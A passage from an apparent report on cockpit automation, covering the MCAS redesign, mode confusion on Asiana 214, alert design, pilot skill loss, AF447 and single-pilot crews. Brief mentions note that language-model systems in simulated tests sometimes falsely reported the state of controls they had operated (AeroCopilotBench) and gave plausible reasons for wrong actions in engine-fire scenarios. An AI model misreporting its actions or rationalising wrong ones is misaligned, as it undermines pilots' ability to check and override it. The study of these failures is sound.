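The US investigators disagreed with that word. The NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its comments separately because Ethiopia had left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022). It accepted that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. France's BEA also criticised the report, according to Key.Aero, and thought the crew's actions and coordination deserved more attention, including before MCAS first activated.

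They also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The US side thought a bird had probably struck it. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found no bird remains beside the runway and considered an electrical fault possible. The search covered only about 3,000 feet of a 12,400-foot runway, so it is weak evidence against a bird strike. Whatever the cause, a false reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

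The NTSB is probably right that the aircraft was recoverable at first. If the captain had trimmed fully before the cutout and reduced thrust, the crew would have had far less force to hold. But this is more a criticism of the crew than a defence of the design. Boeing relied on pilots to be the safeguard against a sensor failure, and of the three crews that faced one, only the crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit completed the expected procedure.

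### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash. The FAA reviewed Boeing's changes before the aircraft returned to service in the United States in November 2020 (FAA, 2020).

MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the software disables the speed trim system, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above its activation threshold. Its total movement is also limited, and Boeing says pilots can always override that movement with the control column. The FAA also required revised checklists, simulator training and an alert for when the sensor readings differ.

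The table applies the conditions for an effective override to the two accidents and matches each with the change that addresses it.

| Condition | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot notices the need | Countered each movement but apparently did not recognise a runaway | Recognised a trim problem after about half a minute | Sensor alert and simulator training |
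| The pilot knows which control to use | No description of MCAS in the manuals | First officer suggested the cutout switches | MCAS described; checklists revised |
| The pilot can reach and move it | Trim and cutout switches within reach | Cutout worked, but the hand wheel was too hard to turn | Movement limit makes the wheel less critical |
| The system responds | Stopped for the trim switch, not the column | The same; also stopped for the cutout switches | A pull now outweighs MCAS, though it does not switch it off |
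| The system stays off | Restarted more than 20 times | Restarted after trimming and after the crew restored power | One activation per event; shutdown if the sensors disagree |
| The aircraft is still recoverable | Yes, while the crew kept trimming fully | Increasingly doubtful as speed rose | Movement limit preserves enough elevator control |

Comparing the sensors mainly reduces how often a pilot needs to override MCAS. The comparison would have prevented the activations on all three flights, since the readings differed by about 20 degrees or more. It would not catch two sensors that froze at similar wrong values, as happened on the Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao. The crew would then depend on the other two software changes, which limit MCAS to one nose-down push and leave the pilots able to pull the nose back up.

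The redesign did not make the hand wheel easier to turn at high speed, and either cutout switch still disables the pilots' electric trim along with the automatic trim. If the trim motor runs away for some other reason, the crew still has to stop it before the stabiliser moves too far, and keep the speed low enough that they can turn the wheel by hand.

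## Showing the crew what the system is doing

The crews in the two 737 MAX crashes had switches that would stop MCAS, but no display that identified it. A clearer display helps a pilot notice a problem sooner, which leaves more time to override the system.

Mode awareness is the crew's correct knowledge of what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews when computer displays were new to cockpits, found that pilots most often asked "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" With a cockpit management system, the crew has four things to keep track of:

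- What the system senses. On Qantas Flight 72, the flight control computers acted on a false angle of attack, and the cockpit had no display of that angle.
- What it is doing. At Nagoya, the autopilot moved the stabiliser to its limit without a sound or a light.
- What it will do next. An autopilot in a steady descent may be about to level off or may keep going down, depending on its mode, and the aircraft feels the same either way.
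- How close it is to a limit. In icing, for example, an autopilot may have almost no control left without the pilots knowing.

The flight mode annunciator mostly covers the second of these. It also shows armed modes, which are ready to take over when some condition is met, and this helps a little in predicting what the system will do next. But it shows only the modes' names. When the name changes to HOLD, a pilot has to notice the change, know what HOLD does, and work out what will follow. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to failures at these three points.

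### Twenty pilots and a flight management system

Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that more modes give pilots more to know and more to watch. In the early 1990s, they tested how well airline pilots coped. Of their 20 volunteers, 14 had flown the Boeing 737-300 in service and six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a training device that reproduced the aircraft's flight management system. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. An observer recorded what the pilot did, and the pilot answered questions during quiet periods.

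Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or building a holding pattern. Unusual situations were much harder. Each pilot had to explain how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. If the pilot pulls the levers back below 64 knots, the autothrottle on this aircraft pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Only five expected both of the main autothrottle indications that appear during the take-off run.

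Near the end of the flight, the observer made the glide-slope signal fail. The glide-slope indication and the flight director bars disappeared from the main attitude display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. People notice a new light more quickly than they notice that something has disappeared.

The researchers chose these events because earlier surveys had pointed to them, so the failure rates do not show how often pilots become confused on ordinary flights. For the abandoned take-off, the pilots only described what they would do, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand. The equipment is also more than 30 years old. But later research found similar gaps. In one study, 202 airline pilots explained five cases of unexpected automation behaviour, and between 19% and 86% of the answers to each case were complete and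 correct. Pilots with more flying or automation experience did no better.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

Most of the pilots in the 737 trainer did not expect the autothrottle to move the thrust levers in a situation where it would have. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 crew approaching San Francisco made the opposite mistake, expecting the autothrottle to move the levers when it would not.

The weather was clear, but the airport's glide-slope transmitter was out of service and the aircraft was too high. The pilot flying was a captain training on the 777, with 33.5 hours of supervised airline flying on the type. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) follows the modes step by step.

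The pilot flying had set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing. He then selected flight level change mode, expecting a steeper descent. Because the aircraft was below 3,000 feet, the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle added thrust to climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose by hand. Pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which its motors release the levers and the thrust stays where the pilot leaves it.

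From then on, nothing was controlling the speed. Cox, the NTSB's operations investigator on the case, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots. The aircraft passed 500 feet at 137 knots, exactly the selected speed, and very close to the right path. A pilot who glanced at either reading would have found it reassuring, even though the engines were at idle and the aircraft was sinking too fast. The speed then dropped below 137 knots, and the instructor pushed the levers forward 28 seconds later. The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

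The 777's autothrottle has a low-speed wake-up function that does not work in HOLD mode. All three pilots in the cockpit told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to engage and maintain the speed.

The annunciator had changed to a green HOLD, and none of the three noticed. Even if the pilot flying had read it correctly, he might still have expected the autothrottle to control the speed, because he believed it was "always working".

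NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives the probable cause as the crew's mishandling of the descent, the unintended deactivation of speed control, the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed and their late go-around. It lists the complexity of the automation and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors. Boeing had designed the aircraft's low-speed alert for cruise. On an approach, such an alert may need to come earlier, because the aircraft has little height to trade for speed and the engines take several seconds to respond.

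Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* quotes Cox as saying that a wake-up function that worked in HOLD would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before impact. The FAA had already "strongly encouraged" Boeing in 2011 to make wake-up available in every mode on the 787, according to Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change*.

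Cox also found it hard to understand why three pilots with the runway in full view did not act sooner. That is a fair point, but the crew had to notice that something had stopped happening, and the pilots in the 737 trainer were also bad at this.

### Controls that move and controls that stay still

The 777's thrust levers normally move when the autothrottle changes the thrust. On Airbus fly-by-wire airliners, the pilots leave the levers in a fixed notch and the computers vary the thrust without moving them.

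Moving thrust levers let pilots feel a thrust change by hand or see it in their peripheral vision, without reading a display. The levers also match the actual thrust, so a pilot who takes over starts from the right setting. With fixed levers, the pilot has to match the levers to the actual thrust before disconnecting the automation, or the thrust may jump to the lever setting. But fixed levers need no motors, which can fail or jam. Their position shows the most thrust the automation may use, and the engine displays show the actual thrust more precisely than a lever can.

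Asiana 214 shows a weakness of moving thrust levers. They stop moving when the autothrottle is in HOLD mode, and none of the pilots could remember afterwards where the levers had been. But one accident can't show that moving levers are useless, since nobody counts the flights on which a pilot felt the levers slide back, looked at the speed and corrected it.

On Boeing airliners, the two control columns are linked, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing. Airbus sidesticks move independently. If both pilots use them at once, the computers add the two inputs together and a voice announces "dual input". Either pilot can take sole control by holding a button.

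The strongest argument for linking the two pilots' sticks is that the pilot monitoring can't easily check a command they can't see. Critics of unlinked sticks often cite Air France Flight 447, on which one pilot kept pulling back while the aircraft was stalled. The argument for leaving them unlinked is that a jammed stick, or an unconscious pilot slumped on it, does not affect the other pilot's stick. The takeover button also quickly settles which pilot has control, whereas linked columns can turn a disagreement into a contest of strength, as on the EgyptAir 767. Some newer business jets have sidesticks linked electronically by motors, so each pilot can feel the other's inputs without a mechanical connection.

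Accident records are a poor way to decide between these designs, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft also differ in envelope protection, displays and pilot training. Isolating the link's effect would take simulator trials that change nothing else.

For each control that a cockpit management system operates, including the landing gear lever, the designer must choose whether the system physically moves the control. Moving it seems better for anything a pilot checks at a glance.

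### Alerts, checklists and logs

A moving lever can't show how urgent a problem is. The US alerting rule for large aircraft, reproduced in FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), defines three levels of urgency for alerts.

| Alert | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
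| Advisory | No set urgency | Perhaps later | Anything except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. HOLD was a normal mode indication, not a warning or caution, so the rule did not require a sound or a bright colour when it appeared.

The rule also requires an alert to disappear when its cause is gone. On an airliner, a warning that stays lit should therefore mean that the problem is still there. Two language models assumed the opposite about an electrical fire in a simulated Cessna.

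Pilots must also be able to understand alerts when several occur together, and designers must minimise false and unnecessary ones. That is difficult when one bad sensor feeds several systems, as it did on the MAX. FAA guidance compiled by the US Department of Transportation (2013) gives time-critical warnings the highest priority on a shared display. Their tones should repeat until the condition ends, unless the noise interferes with the crew's response.

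The US Department of Transportation also sets out a format for alert messages that gives the system, the location and the condition, as in "HYD 1 FAIL". The wording should lead the crew to the correct checklist. An electronic checklist can then tick off the items that sensors confirm, leaving the pilots to tick the rest.

If a management system carries out some of the steps, the checklist also needs to show whether the crew or the system did each one. A log can record the time, the control, the commanded position and the resulting state. The resulting state has to come from sensors rather than the software's own report, which was sometimes false in AeroCopilotBench. A pilot who disengages the system halfway through a procedure could then continue from the first unticked item.

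eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* covers cockpit equipment more broadly. Where safety depends on it, the equipment must make the crew aware of the effects of their own actions. Its behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" and let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors that manufacturers can reasonably expect.

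The autothrottle's HOLD mode fits that description badly. When the pilot flying pulled the levers back to reduce thrust, he also switched off automatic speed control without knowing it. But the FAA published the rule in May 2013, only two months before the crash, and the 777 had been in service since 1995. A new cockpit management system for a large aircraft would have to meet the rule. Meeting the "predictable" requirement would be much harder for software that chooses among courses of action than for an autothrottle with a few modes.

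### Actions, reasons and outcomes

An annunciator can show that an autopilot is in a climb mode, but a management system that shuts down an engine also needs to show why. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed a model for this at the US Army Research Laboratory. It divides what an automated agent can show its operator into three levels:

1. Its current actions and plans: "Shutting down the left engine."
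2. Its reasoning: "Both fire detectors report a fire."
3. The outcome it predicts, with the uncertainty: "Nearest suitable airport in 18 to 22 minutes on one engine."

Conventional cockpits show the third level least. Giving a range of times is also more honest than giving a single figure, because a pilot deciding whether to accept the plan needs to know how wrong the estimate might be.

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarises simulation experiments on the model, some with a robot working with a squad of soldiers and others with an operator managing several unmanned vehicles. Operators consistently performed better when the agent showed more, and they rated it as more trustworthy. This supports showing reasons and predictions, but these operators were not also flying an aircraft. Higher trust is a benefit only if it is warranted,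 so a useful trial has to include cases where the agent is wrong and count how often people notice the error.

Evidence from cockpits is more limited. Pilots in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate trial reported a lower workload with the associate, which displayed its estimate of what they were doing. But it also rearranged the screens and offered plans, so the trial can't show how much that display contributed.

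More recent aviation studies have looked at software that gives advice or directs traffic. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a trial in which pilots completed a Black Hawk preflight checklist in virtual reality with three kinds of guidance, while a headset measured their brain activity. A preflight checklist suits a first experiment, but the situation doesn't worsen while the pilot reads, and the experimenter helped anyone who got stuck.

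Air traffic controllers work under time pressure. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, report preliminary findings from controllers who examined software agents designed to do their job. To trust an agent, the controllers needed to see how it reached its decisions, understand the explanation during live work, and judge its actions professionally competent. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), another study of UK controllers, found that they learn from experience where a tool is reliable and adjust as they go, rather than simply trusting or distrusting it. Pilots would have fewer chances to learn how reliable a tool is in an engine shutdown, which most of them will rarely see outside a simulator.

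### When more explanation does not help

People commonly read about four words a second, so a 40-word explanation would take up an entire ten-second veto period and leave the pilot no time to decide. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005) reports that pilots in a simulator seldom tried to diagnose why the automation had disturbed the flight path, partly because they lacked the knowledge and partly because they lacked the time. The design of the cockpit feedback also delayed detection, which let the disturbances grow.

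Limited time is easier to deal with than a false but plausible reason, because a designer can show the action first and the full reasoning later. Suppose a damaged wire makes a fire detector report a fire in a healthy engine. The system can logically explain that it is shutting down the engine because of the fire, and a more detailed explanation would only make the mistake more convincing. Language models add another risk because they can produce a sensible-sounding reason for the wrong action, as several did in the simulated Seminole engine fires.

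A pilot can catch such errors only by comparing the explanation with something independent of it. The display should therefore prioritize the readings behind a decision, especially any that disagree, over a written explanation. Two readings from the same sensor should count as one.

More explanation is generally better for planning a diversion in cruise, when the pilot has minutes to question the plan. During an engine fire, a few facts the pilot can check are more useful than a longer explanation.

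### A display for an engine shutdown

Suppose a twin-engine airliner is in cruise and the management system detects a fire in the left engine. The system will shut the engine down in 20 seconds unless a pilot vetoes the shutdown. The readings and times in this example are invented.

| Part | What the pilot sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | ENG 1 FIRE, in red, with a bell | Gives the system, location and condition |
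| Evidence | Detector A: fire. Detector B: fire. Temperature rising. | Lets the pilot compare the readings with the engine display |
| Proposed action | Shut down LEFT engine | Names the engine, to catch a mix-up |
| Expected result | Right engine normal. Descend to 24,000 feet. | Shows what comes next and the new height limit |
| Time left | Shutdown in 20 seconds | Counts down, so silence has a known consequence |
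| Override | KEEP RUNNING: button on left lever | Puts the veto where the pilot's hand already goes |

The alert is red, but the countdown and the override label should be white, because the FAA rule limits the use of red and amber outside alerts. A pilot who agrees with the shutdown can carry it out immediately with the normal controls.

The screen has 32 words and takes about eight seconds to read. If the pilot also needs three seconds to notice the alert, four to decide and one to press the button, the total is 16 seconds, leaving four to spare. A radio call that delayed the pilot by five seconds would make the veto one second too late. A pilot who had practised with the display could read only the alert, the evidence and the proposed action, which total 15 words. That would cut the response to about 12 seconds, so the veto would be in time even with the radio call.

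If detector B reports no fire, the screen should show that in the evidence line, and the system should cancel the countdown and prompt the pilots to decide. One of the detectors is wrong, and the system can't reliably determine which. The pilots may be able to find out by checking the other engine readings or asking the cabin crew to look out of a window.

When a pilot presses the button, the countdown to engine shutdown should stop, but the fire alert should stay on. The screen can show that the engine is running at the pilot's request, and a new countdown should start only if there is new evidence. If the shutdown goes ahead, the same area of the screen can change to a log showing that the fuel valve has closed, with the time and the sensor reading that confirms it, and that the extinguisher has not yet been discharged.

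## Whether the pilot can still take over

The engine-shutdown display gives a pilot 20 seconds to press a button. This helps only if the pilot is awake, looking at the screen and able to judge whether the engine is really on fire. Engineers can check on the ground that an override exists and works, but not what state the pilot will be in when it is needed.

Several human limits can delay or prevent an override. The pilot has to detect the problem, decide what to do, act and recover the aircraft within the time available, and each limit affects how long one or more of these steps take.

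| Limit | What happens | What it mainly slows |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of vigilance | Attention drifts because nothing has happened for a long time | Detection |
| Over-reliance | The pilot accepts what the automation does or reports without checking it | Detection, decision |
| Startle | A sudden shock interrupts the pilot's thinking | Decision |
| Skill loss | Without practice, the pilot flies less precisely or reasons less well | Decision, recovery |
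| Fatigue | The pilot reacts slowly and may fall asleep for a few seconds | All four |
| Sleep inertia | A pilot who has just woken is groggy and overestimates their own fitness | Decision |
| Incapacitation | Illness or lack of oxygen leaves the pilot confused or unconscious | All four, or prevents the override entirely |

Pilots who rely too much on automation can misjudge a situation even when the display is well designed. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire message while the engine's other readings stayed normal. The pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered other indications of a fire that had never appeared.

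### The tasks that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the best-known argument about these limits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which means watching the automation and taking over when it can't cope.
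2. People are bad at watching. Even a motivated person can't attend properly to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the system and an understanding of its present state. The first two fade without use, and the third takes time to build.
4. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

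The more reliable the automation is, the less practice its operators get. Bainbridge added that automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator learns of it late. For example, an autopilot can hold the wings level in ice until it can no longer compensate. She also noted that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by hand, but their successors would not have.

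Her argument means that a designer can't assume the pilot will remain an equally good backup. It does not show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. If automation makes a difficult takeover ten times rarer and crews twice as likely to fail at it, the number of failures still falls by four-fifths.

One option is to train pilots for the tasks they rarely perform. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, and airlines already rehearse emergencies in simulators. But pilots can learn to expect the standard exercises. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on events such as a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well when an event came in the familiar way, but much less consistently when it came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had practised with varied, unpredictable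 problems handled a surprise better than those who had practised the same problems in a predictable order. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 20 pilots, and training can't rehearse failures that nobody has foreseen.

The other response is to change the design. A system can warn the crew as it approaches its limits, or leave the pilots enough of the work to keep them involved. Control by consent keeps them somewhat involved, provided they do not approve everything out of habit. A designer can also automate the emergency response itself, as with Auto GCAS and emergency autoland, so that nobody has to take over. This works for the emergencies the designer anticipated but, as in Bainbridge's first step, leaves the pilot to handle fewer but stranger failures.

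### Hands and reasoning

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler, 2014) tested which skills pilots lose. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation each pilot could use, graded the flying, and asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about.

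The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the reasoning that hand flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who did worse at these tasks tended to report more thoughts unrelated to the flight while the automation was on.

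Casner and Schooler (2014) measured those thoughts in a related experiment with 18 pilots. With more automation, the share of thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%, while the share about the flight more broadly, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%. The automation therefore gave pilots time to think ahead, as its designers intended. But when the flight was going to plan, 21% of thoughts were unrelated to it, compared with 7% when it was going badly.

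Neither experiment had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the results show weak reasoning but don't directly show that it had declined. The link with wandering thoughts is also only a correlation. Later evidence is less reassuring about manual skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand and measured how far they strayed from the radio beams. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Both findings can hold because a pilot can fly well enough to satisfy an examiner and still be less precise than before.

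A cockpit management system would take over diagnosis and the choice of procedure. These tasks are closer to the reasoning that Casner and colleagues found weakest. Pilots who supervise the system might get less practice at the judgement they need to overrule it.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet at night between Rio de Janeiro and Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain left for a rest break, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. About eight minutes later, according to the BEA's final report (2012), ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings fell, the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the computers changed to alternate law, which removed the stall protection.

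The aircraft was still flying normally, and the airspeed on the captain's display was wrong for just 29 seconds. The crew needed only to keep the nose and thrust close to where they had been. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and left its safe envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told him to go back down, but was soon busy calling the captain.

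The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. As the measured airspeed dropped further, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot flying took the correct action and lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so lowering the nose appeared to set it off.

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the angle of attack was around 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. None of the three pilots identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

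The crew had complete control of the aircraft but did not understand what it was doing. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, and the handover left them no time to work out its cause. The case closely fits Bainbridge's argument, but the handling was also poor from the first few seconds, so lost reasoning skill is not the whole explanation.

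Supporters of smaller crews can cite this accident because two pilots were awake at the controls and the second one's correct advice did not save the aircraft. Opponents can point to the captain's return, which shows how little a pilot may be able to do after arriving in the middle of an emergency. A pilot who has just woken up would find it harder to help.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

Airlines carry three or four pilots on very long flights so that two can be at the controls while the others rest. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCOs), two pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but one would fly alone in cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations (SiPOs) would put only one pilot on board. EASA commissioned a study of both, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025)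 gives the results for eMCOs.

The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They studied fatigue, boredom and waking in an A320 simulator, and normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator. They then went through a list of events in cruise and asked whether one pilot with the proposed equipment could handle each as safely as two pilots do now.

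| Event | Problem with one pilot awake |
|---|---|
| The cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet | The sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand and put on a mask |
| Fire or smoke | One pilot has to find the source and plan a landing, perhaps with a groggy colleague helping |
| Engine failure | Nobody confirms which engine has failed before the pilot acts |
| A fault without an alert, such as a false satellite position | One possibly tired person has to notice it |
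| A passenger falls ill | One pilot decides whether and where to divert |
| A security threat | The resting pilot may be unable to reach the cockpit |

In the A320 simulator, the pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable, but they were bored, and 80% of the crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In the A350 simulator, one pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew discovered the mistake only when the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

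Crews responded to an engine fire equally well whether or not one member had just been asleep. This evidence is limited because there were few crews. The sleeper was also already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test a fire that wakes the sleeper.

Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. The study therefore recommends keeping a newly woken pilot away from the controls and out of decisions at first, but most participants in the A350 found this hard to follow. Some thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to sit out an emergency. European guidance already lets one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes and then requires 20 minutes of recovery. A manufacturer can fairly describe the new concept as an extension of this guidance, though the trial procedure kept the second pilot away for 150 minutes.

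The pilot flying alone must stay strapped in, but healthy pilots need to use the toilet on average a little more than every two hours. A pilot who can't wait has to hand over to someone who may still be half asleep.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA adopted the finding for current cockpits and listed five problem areas: detecting incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checks and physical needs. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. The study does not rule out a safe future version of the concept, but in aviation whoever wants a change must prove that it is safe.

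### The smart cockpit and its view of the pilot

EASA proposes a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, and provide some protection against security threats. The agency wants evidence that this technology is beneficial with two pilots on board before considering smaller crews.

Monitoring the pilot is the least mature part. A camera can track how long the eyelids stay closed, a sign of drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light can interfere. Sensors that measure heart or brain activity directly are too intrusive for most pilots to accept, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Software can look for illogical control inputs, but in cruise a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods. A prompt that requires a key press, like the dead man's switch on a train, can check the pilot during those periods, but it can miss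 a confused pilot who is still able to press a key. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that measures every kind of impairment.

A human colleague can also be slow to notice that a pilot is incapacitated. In a 1971 experiment that Rutten and colleagues cite, crews took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a simulated subtle incapacitation. But a colleague can notice sweating or odd remarks and ask a question. A flight attendant who looks in every 15 minutes would usually notice too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

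The errors of a monitoring system depend heavily on what it is meant to detect. Complete medical incapacitation happens less than once in a million flight hours, but subtle impairment is much more common. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) uses a survey with 6,300 respondents, in which pilots noticed subtle impairment in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That figure is a rough estimate, because the survey did not define the term and the figure probably includes fatigue.

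Suppose a detector raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours. If it detects only complete incapacitation, it will produce at least 1,000 false alarms for each real case. If it detects half of all cases of subtle impairment, it will produce one false alarm for each correct alarm. Crews would soon learn to ignore the first detector, but the second could be useful as long as a false alarm has only minor consequences.

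The response to an alarm should therefore escalate gradually. The system can first ask the pilot to respond, then wake the colleague, and only then divert the aircraft. A designer has to choose which error to risk, because locking the controls at the first alarm could deny control of a working aircraft to a pilot who was only squinting, while always letting the pilot cancel could leave a confused pilot in control.

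### Decisions since the study

In January 2025, before the results came out, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the rulemaking task for smart cockpits as on hold, as of 31 October 2025, and the research project as completed. So Europe is not currently writing rules for smaller airline crews. That could change soon, because EASA's *Addendum to EPAS Vol I (2023-2025)* (2026) announces a fully revised plan towards the end of 2026.

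Cockpit automation continues. According to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026), the FAA and EASA agreed to speed up the integration of automated flight deck technologies. They can do this while keeping two pilots.

*FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the US FAA recently ended a 40-year exemption that had let one pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series business jets, a group of about 1,250 aircraft. *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026) dates the change to 29 September. The exemption dates from long before the smart cockpit, so its end is weak evidence of how the FAA would treat a new airliner with far more automation.

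### The dispute over the second pilot

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine single-pilot airline flights, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus expected the technology to be ready on some aircraft by 2025 and worked with Cathay Pacific on long flights with only one pilot in the cockpit most of the time. Supporters argue that little happens during cruise, that airlines would save money and need fewer pilots, who are scarce, and that crews have been shrinking for decades. In the 1950s, an airliner could have a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots.

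Past crew reductions are a weaker precedent for single-pilot flight than they seem. When equipment took over the radio operator's and navigator's tasks, two pilots remained to check each other, and going from two pilots to one removes that check. The savings are also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also let two pilots fly for longer, and found no sign that regulators would.

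Developers of emergency automation have a narrower and better argument. Garmin, for example, defends Autoland on the grounds that an imperfect system is better than no pilot. That argument would also apply if a lone airline pilot collapsed during cruise, but not if a conscious pilot picked the wrong airport.

Pilot unions call the plan commercially driven. The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, says it raises "serious and unresolved safety concerns". The unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so the dispute is better judged on the evidence than on either side's interests. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) says the subject became so sensitive that the research team cancelled its social media plans and EASA kept the project out of public conferences.

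The unions have a strong medical argument. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025), which the US pilots' union ALPA reprinted, explains that medical standards for airline pilots assume a second pilot who reduces the risk from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. The "1% rule" allows a pilot up to a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year, which is about one in a million per hour when spread over the year's 8,760 hours. The second pilot lowers the risk of an accident to about one in a billion per hour.

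A sleeping pilot would still provide part of the factor of 1,000, because an aircraft on autopilot in cruise can wait for help much longer than one about to land. Simons and colleagues conclude that regulators need a new way to assess the risk. Simons was also a subcontractor on the EASA study, so the two publications are not fully independent.

US accident records from the 1980s support the unions too. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and all 51 flights ended safely because the other pilot took over. On charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations, all on flights with a single pilot, led to 32 deaths. But those aircraft had nothing like emergency autoland, so the figures only show that a second pilot is safer than no backup.

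The main disagreement is whether automation can replace the second pilot's cross-check. That check consists of several jobs, and automation is much closer to doing some of them than others.

| What the second pilot does | How close automation is | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Catches a slip in a known procedure | Close: software can block the shutdown of a healthy engine | Simulator trials with deliberate slips |
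| Questions a judgement, such as the choice of airport | Unproven | Trials with flawed plans, counting missed errors and wrong objections |
| Notices an impaired colleague | Slower and less accurate than a person | Detection times on ordinary flights, compared with the human average of 90 seconds |
| Takes over | Certified for some light aircraft | Tests on an airliner, including with faulty sensors |

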